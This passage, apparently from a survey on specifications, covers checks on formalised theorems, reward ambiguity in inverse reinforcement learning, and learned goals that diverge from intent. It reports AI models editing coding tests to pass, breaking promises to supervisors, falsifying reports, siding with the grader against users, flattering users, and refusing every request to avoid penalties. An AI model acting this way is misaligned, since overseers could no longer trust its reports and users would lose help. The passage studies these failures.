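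Examples like these can also be used to train models that write specifications. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give each Lean specification a logical version and an executable one, and prove that the two agree on all valid inputs. Attempts at these proofs revealed errors in 31 of 3,037 problems, all of which had passed the tests and the language-model judges. But two versions can agree because they share a misunderstanding, which experts found in nine of the 300 problems they reviewed.

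### Error rates

Mei and Douglas combined language-model judges, back-translation, numerical tests and vacuity checks, and accepted a statement only if it passed all of them. Their main measure is the accepted-error rate, the share of accepted statements that are wrong. The table compares the combination with a single judge, GPT-5.5, on three collections, the first from their own translation project.

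| Collection | Wrong among accepted, combined | Correct statements flagged, combined | Wrong among accepted, GPT-5.5 | Correct statements flagged, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 5 of 105 (4.8%) | 45.1% | 28 of 178 (15.7%) | 17.6% |
| Beyond Compilation | 3 of 154 (1.9%) | 38.4% | 10 of 227 (4.4%) | 11.4% |
| ProofNet | 14 of 153 (9.2%) | 14.7% | 26 of 176 (14.8%) | 8.0% |

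The combination accepted fewer incorrect statements in every collection, but it also rejected many more statements labelled correct. In Beyond Compilation, a set of graduate-level problems, experts found real defects in 61 of the rejected statements that were labelled correct, and 43 of these defects were in the English source. Another 35 rejections were false alarms. The combination also accepted three statements labelled incorrect, but the experts thought two of them were correct.

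These rates depend on how many wrong statements a collection contains. In the first collection, 289 of 471 were wrong, some deliberately, so the same checks would have a lower accepted-error rate on a collection with fewer mistakes. Mei and Douglas also developed their checks on this material, so the result may look better than it would elsewhere. The other two collections had no finished proofs for the opaque test, so little of the benefit there can have come from vacuity detection.

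Che and colleagues ran *ProofPatch* on 1,527 statements that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful, to measure what a prover can establish without relying on a language model. The tool flagged 47 statements for counterexamples or contradictory hypotheses, and 45 of them were labelled unfaithful, a precision of 96%. The other two were labelled faithful but are false when n is 0, so their labels may be wrong. When unnecessary hypotheses were also counted, the tool flagged 85 statements with a precision of 88%.

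The tool found only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the others were true and had consistent hypotheses but concerned the wrong thing, such as a different set of numbers. Six of the 47 flags were for contradictory hypotheses, and some of those six were in statements that Che and colleagues had constructed as tests. Provable vacuity was therefore a small part of the problem in this sample, though the count excludes any contradictions that were too hard for the provers.

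A language model used as a judge found 87% of the unfaithful statements. It was much less reliable on graduate-level mathematics, where only 40 of the 78 statements it flagged were labelled unfaithful. *ProofPatch* flagged eight statements there, and seven of them were labelled unfaithful. A flag from the prover is therefore strong evidence of a fault, but the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that a statement is faithful, so a person still has to read it.

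That person's judgement can also go out of date. If someone later changes a definition, every theorem that uses it may change meaning while its text stays the same. *ProofPatch* therefore records the definitions behind each approved statement and flags the statement for a new review when any of them changes. Che and colleagues simulated reviews of 12,898 theorems across successive versions of Lean's mathematics library, and the tool flagged 118 for a new review, including 78 whose text had not changed. The tool can also lock a statement so that an agent can't weaken it to make a proof easier. In 344 runs with an AI agent, it accepted no file in which a locked statement had changed or a proof was missing.

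## Learned goals with trivial or unintended solutions

When a machine learns a goal from examples, a reviewer has no written statement to compare with its purpose, as they would with a theorem or a contract. The examples are the specification, and any goal that fits them all satisfies it. Some of these goals are trivial, and others match the intended goal on every example but differ from it elsewhere.

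### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Suppose the office owner stops writing requirements and lets the robot watch an employee instead. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns as much of a given reward as possible.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the rewards that fit a given policy. Let R list the reward for each of finitely many states, and let γ be the discount factor. Suppose the person takes the same action in every state. (Any fixed policy can be described this way by relabelling the actions in each state.) The matrix P₁ contains the probabilities of moving between states under this action, and Pₐ contains those for another action a.

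1. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so V = R + γP₁V. Solving this gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.
2. The reward in the current state is the same whatever the person does there, so only the next state matters. In the proof that Oh gives in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the person's action is therefore optimal exactly when P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state, for every other action a.
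3. Substituting for V gives the condition (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

If R is zero in every state, the left side is zero and the condition holds, whatever the person did. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that every policy is optimal for a reward of zero, so this reward always solves the problem. A robot that learned this reward would have no reason to copy the employee or do anything else.

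Suppose an office has two states, wall button up and wall button down. At each step the employee can press the button, which makes it down at the next step, or release it, which makes it up. The employee always presses. Let u be the reward while the button is up and d the reward while it is down. Under this policy the button is down at the next step from either state, so the values of the two states differ only by the difference in current reward, d − u. The condition therefore reduces to d ≥ u.

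The data therefore rule out only rewards that favour the button being up. The pair u = 0, d = 1 fits, but so do u = d = 0, u = d = −5, and u = −1,000, d = 0.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Ng and Russell choose the reward that gives the observed action the largest margin over the next best one. They limit the size of the rewards because the margin could otherwise grow without end. They can also subtract a penalty for large rewards, which leaves most states with a reward of zero.

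In the two-state office, suppose each reward lies between −1 and 1. The margins in the two states add up to 2(d − u), and the penalty is λ(|d| + |u|), where the designer chooses λ. If λ is less than 2, the best choice is d = 1 and u = −1. If λ is greater than 2, the best choice is zero in both states, which is the trivial solution again. With a small λ, the method assigns the employee the strongest preference the limits allow, although someone who barely preferred the button down would behave the same way.

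Maximum-entropy methods assume instead that people make mistakes, and that worse mistakes are rarer. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes one such method as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning. It makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its value. Suppose the employee presses nine times in ten, the discount factor is 0.9 and the noise parameter is 1. The odds of 9 to 1 then give 0.9(d − u) = ln 9, so d − u is about 2.4. With a reward of zero, the employee would press and release equally often, so the data now rule that reward out.

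This depends on why the employee sometimes releases the button. If it happens every day at lunchtime out of habit, the method wrongly infers a weaker preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) warn in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that repeated human mistakes of this sort make the inference inaccurate.

A trivial solution also exists if the reward can depend on the action as well as the state. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that using the logarithm of each action's probability as the reward fits any observed behaviour perfectly. For the employee, this reward is about −0.1 for pressing and −2.3 for releasing. It only restates what the employee did, and it would still reward the same movement if someone disconnected the button.

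### Ambiguity that matters and ambiguity that does not

A robot may not need to learn the exact reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng) gives an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward but performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by that unknown reward, assuming the reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general test, in which ambiguity about the reward is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result.

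They prove that if a person acts exactly as the maximum-entropy model assumes, the behaviour determines the reward up to two kinds of change.

- **Potential shaping** assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run these additions cancel out, apart from −Φ of the starting state, which no action can affect.
- **Redistribution** moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Outcomes that never occur can have any reward.

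*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the ambiguity from shaping remains no matter how rich the data are. This ambiguity does no harm in the original office because all the remaining rewards rank every policy in the same order, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

The result is weaker if the method assumes that the person acts optimally. The person's behaviour then determines which policies are best, but usually not how the others compare. Even this requires assuming that the person sometimes takes every optimal action. With that assumption, observing that an employee always presses would rule out the zero reward, because the zero reward makes releasing optimal too.

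The ambiguity becomes harmful when the setting changes. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each step that starts with the button down and 0 for the rest, with a discount factor of 0.9. Shaping with Φ = 100 for "down" and 0 for "up" gives a reward that fits the same behaviour:

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Button stays up | 0 | 0 |
| Button goes down | 0 | 90 |
| Button stays down | 1 | −9 |
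| Button comes up | 1 | −99 |

If the button starts in the up position, pressing it and holding it down earns 9 in total under either reward. But if the robot plans with a discount factor of 0.91, pressing and holding earns 90 − 91 = −1 under the shaped reward, while leaving the button up earns 0, so the robot never presses it.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with any change in the discount factor, however small, as long as actions affect what happens next. It can also happen with any change in the transition probabilities, if rewards can depend on where an action leads. A slightly wrong assumption about the person's discount factor can also produce a large error in the inferred reward.

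These are worst cases. A learning algorithm need not choose the shaped reward in the table, and a penalty on large rewards would count heavily against it. But the preference for small rewards would then come from the algorithm's designer, since the behaviour supports both rewards equally.

Other data can narrow the choice of reward. Observing a person in several environments helps, because a reward that fits by accident in one may not fit in another. People can also compare short stretches of behaviour and choose the better one. Skalse and colleagues find that such comparisons can determine the reward for every possible move. They also find that a person who makes mistakes is more informative than one who never does, because the rate of mistakes shows how close two options are in value. These results require unlimited comparisons and mistakes that follow the assumed formula exactly.

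### When the way of choosing is also unknown

The methods so far assume that they know how a person turns values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and the planner p is whatever process leads from a reward to a policy, biases included. A pair fits if p(R) is the observed policy. For the employee who always presses, many pairs fit:

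| What the employee values | How the employee chooses |
|---|---|
| The button being down | Takes the best action |
| Nothing | Presses whatever the reward is |
| The act of pressing | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Any act except pressing | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| The button being up | Takes the worst action |

The three middle rows are degenerate pairs. The last row negates both the planner and the reward in the first row, which leaves the behaviour unchanged for any pair. Every reward fits any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. So a robot that knew exactly what the employee would do in every situation still could not rule out any reward. Whatever the robot did on the employee's behalf, its loss under some reward would be at least half the largest possible loss.

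Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this result persists even if the learner prefers simple hypotheses, though such a preference usually eliminates results like this. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

1. Given any pair that fits, a short extra program calculates the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward. The behaviour is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.
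2. Given the behaviour, a short program builds each degenerate pair. For the second row of the table, it wraps the behaviour in a planner that ignores the reward, and adds a reward of zero.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
4. Negating both parts of a pair also takes only a short program, so a sensible pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

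What counts as short depends on the programming language, so the argument is restricted to languages that can express these few operations briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify exactly how people fall short of their aims. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is irrational also differ between cultures, and even within one person over time, so a sensible pair contains information that the behaviour does not.

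This conjecture is the part most open to doubt. If human brains do work out actions from something like values, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain the sensible pair, which would then be about as simple as the degenerate pairs. But a learner still couldn't identify the sensible pair by its simplicity, and that pair is about as simple as its opposite whether or not the conjecture is true.

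Another objection is that the argument proves too much, since a physicist could also divide the universe's history into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways. But a physicist who wants only predictions can use any division that gives the right ones. Predictions aren't enough for the robot, which has to know whether the employee would be pleased to find the button down.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People regularly judge one another's aims and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. The assumptions need not be perfect to help. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites work by Chan and colleagues in which explicit models of human irrationality improved the inferred rewards. According to Skalse and Abate, the same work found that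 a wrong model can cause large errors, which shrink as the model becomes more accurate.

Choosing the model is still a problem. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a case where a biased user in one environment behaves exactly like an unbiased user in another environment with rescaled rewards. An AI system that only observes cannot tell which user it is serving, so it has to change something and see how the user responds.

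### Feedback that an empty answer satisfies

Developers train language models on people's judgements of their answers, and this training objective can also have a trivial solution. If raters penalise harmful answers and do nothing else, a model can avoid every penalty by giving the same refusal to every request, much as the packing program always returns 0.

Rewarding useful answers excludes this solution only if the reward is large enough relative to the penalty for harmful ones. If a useful answer scores 1, a harmful one scores -10 and a refusal scores 0, refusing scores better on average whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 11. A model that can't distinguish harmless questions from harmful ones well enough to get below that threshold on any question will refuse them all.

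Approval can also reward an answer that has content but isn't useful. *From Observation to Intervention* describes how language models get immediate approval by repeating the user's initial assumptions. If the user happens to be right, agreement and accuracy produce the same feedback.

### Goals that diverge after training

Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, but the agent learned to run to the right instead. Running right led to the coin during training, so both goals fitted the data.

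*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that this is to be expected, because many rules besides the intended one fit any finite set of training data, and neural networks tend to favour simple rules, including shortcuts. Its example is a vision model that identifies insects by the leaves behind them. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs, simplicity doesn't favour the intended solution.

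Designers can move the coin and see where the agent goes. A harder case is a language model that learns to aim for a high score from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims for a high score acts just like one that aims to serve users. More varied training may not separate them, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's scores also earns full reward on the new tasks.

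In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two aims by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents stated that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference above the users'. The method resembles the vacuity test in model checking, but it changes a belief instead of part of a formula.

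Højmark and colleagues put the preferences in training documents rather than in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test and act accordingly. The documents had to describe two parties with opposing preferences, because when they described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others would share it.

The first test of the method used three versions of an open model, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most comparisons. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

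They then applied the method to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The results changed much less when the conflict in the documents was between two of these other parties. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but smaller and uneven on the other two.

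Another test concerned honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

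In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership, so a model that followed the leadership would have broken its promise more often in the right-hand column. The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader would reward. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

The method also gave a larger average shift towards the grader's preferred style for models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the tests. The shift was 86 percentage points in one of these models, compared with 33 in its original version. In another, it was only 15, compared with 2 in the original.

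This is good evidence that the late version of o3 was aiming partly at its grader, but it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their procedure many times before it worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model could just mean that the procedure had failed.

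### How far the comparison with nonstandard models goes

Training data fit goals that the designer did not intend, just as the axioms of arithmetic have models that their author did not intend. Some of these unintended goals and models are harmless. For example, a shaped reward is harmless in the office where the robot learned it.

More evidence can rule out an unintended learned goal, but it cannot rule out every nonstandard model. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, some nonstandard models remain however many first-order axioms are added, and nobody can observe a nonstandard step to exclude them. An experimenter can, however, move the coin away from the right-hand side of the level, and a single run may then show which goal the agent learned. Invented documents separate the grader from the user in the same way. Other unintended goals will still fit the enlarged data, but each can be tested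 similarly if someone thinks of it and can arrange a case where it leads to different behaviour.

No situation can distinguish between the pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, each of which combines a goal with a way of choosing. An employee who wants the button down and chooses well behaves the same in every office as one who wants it up and always chooses badly. Only an assumption about people can separate the two.
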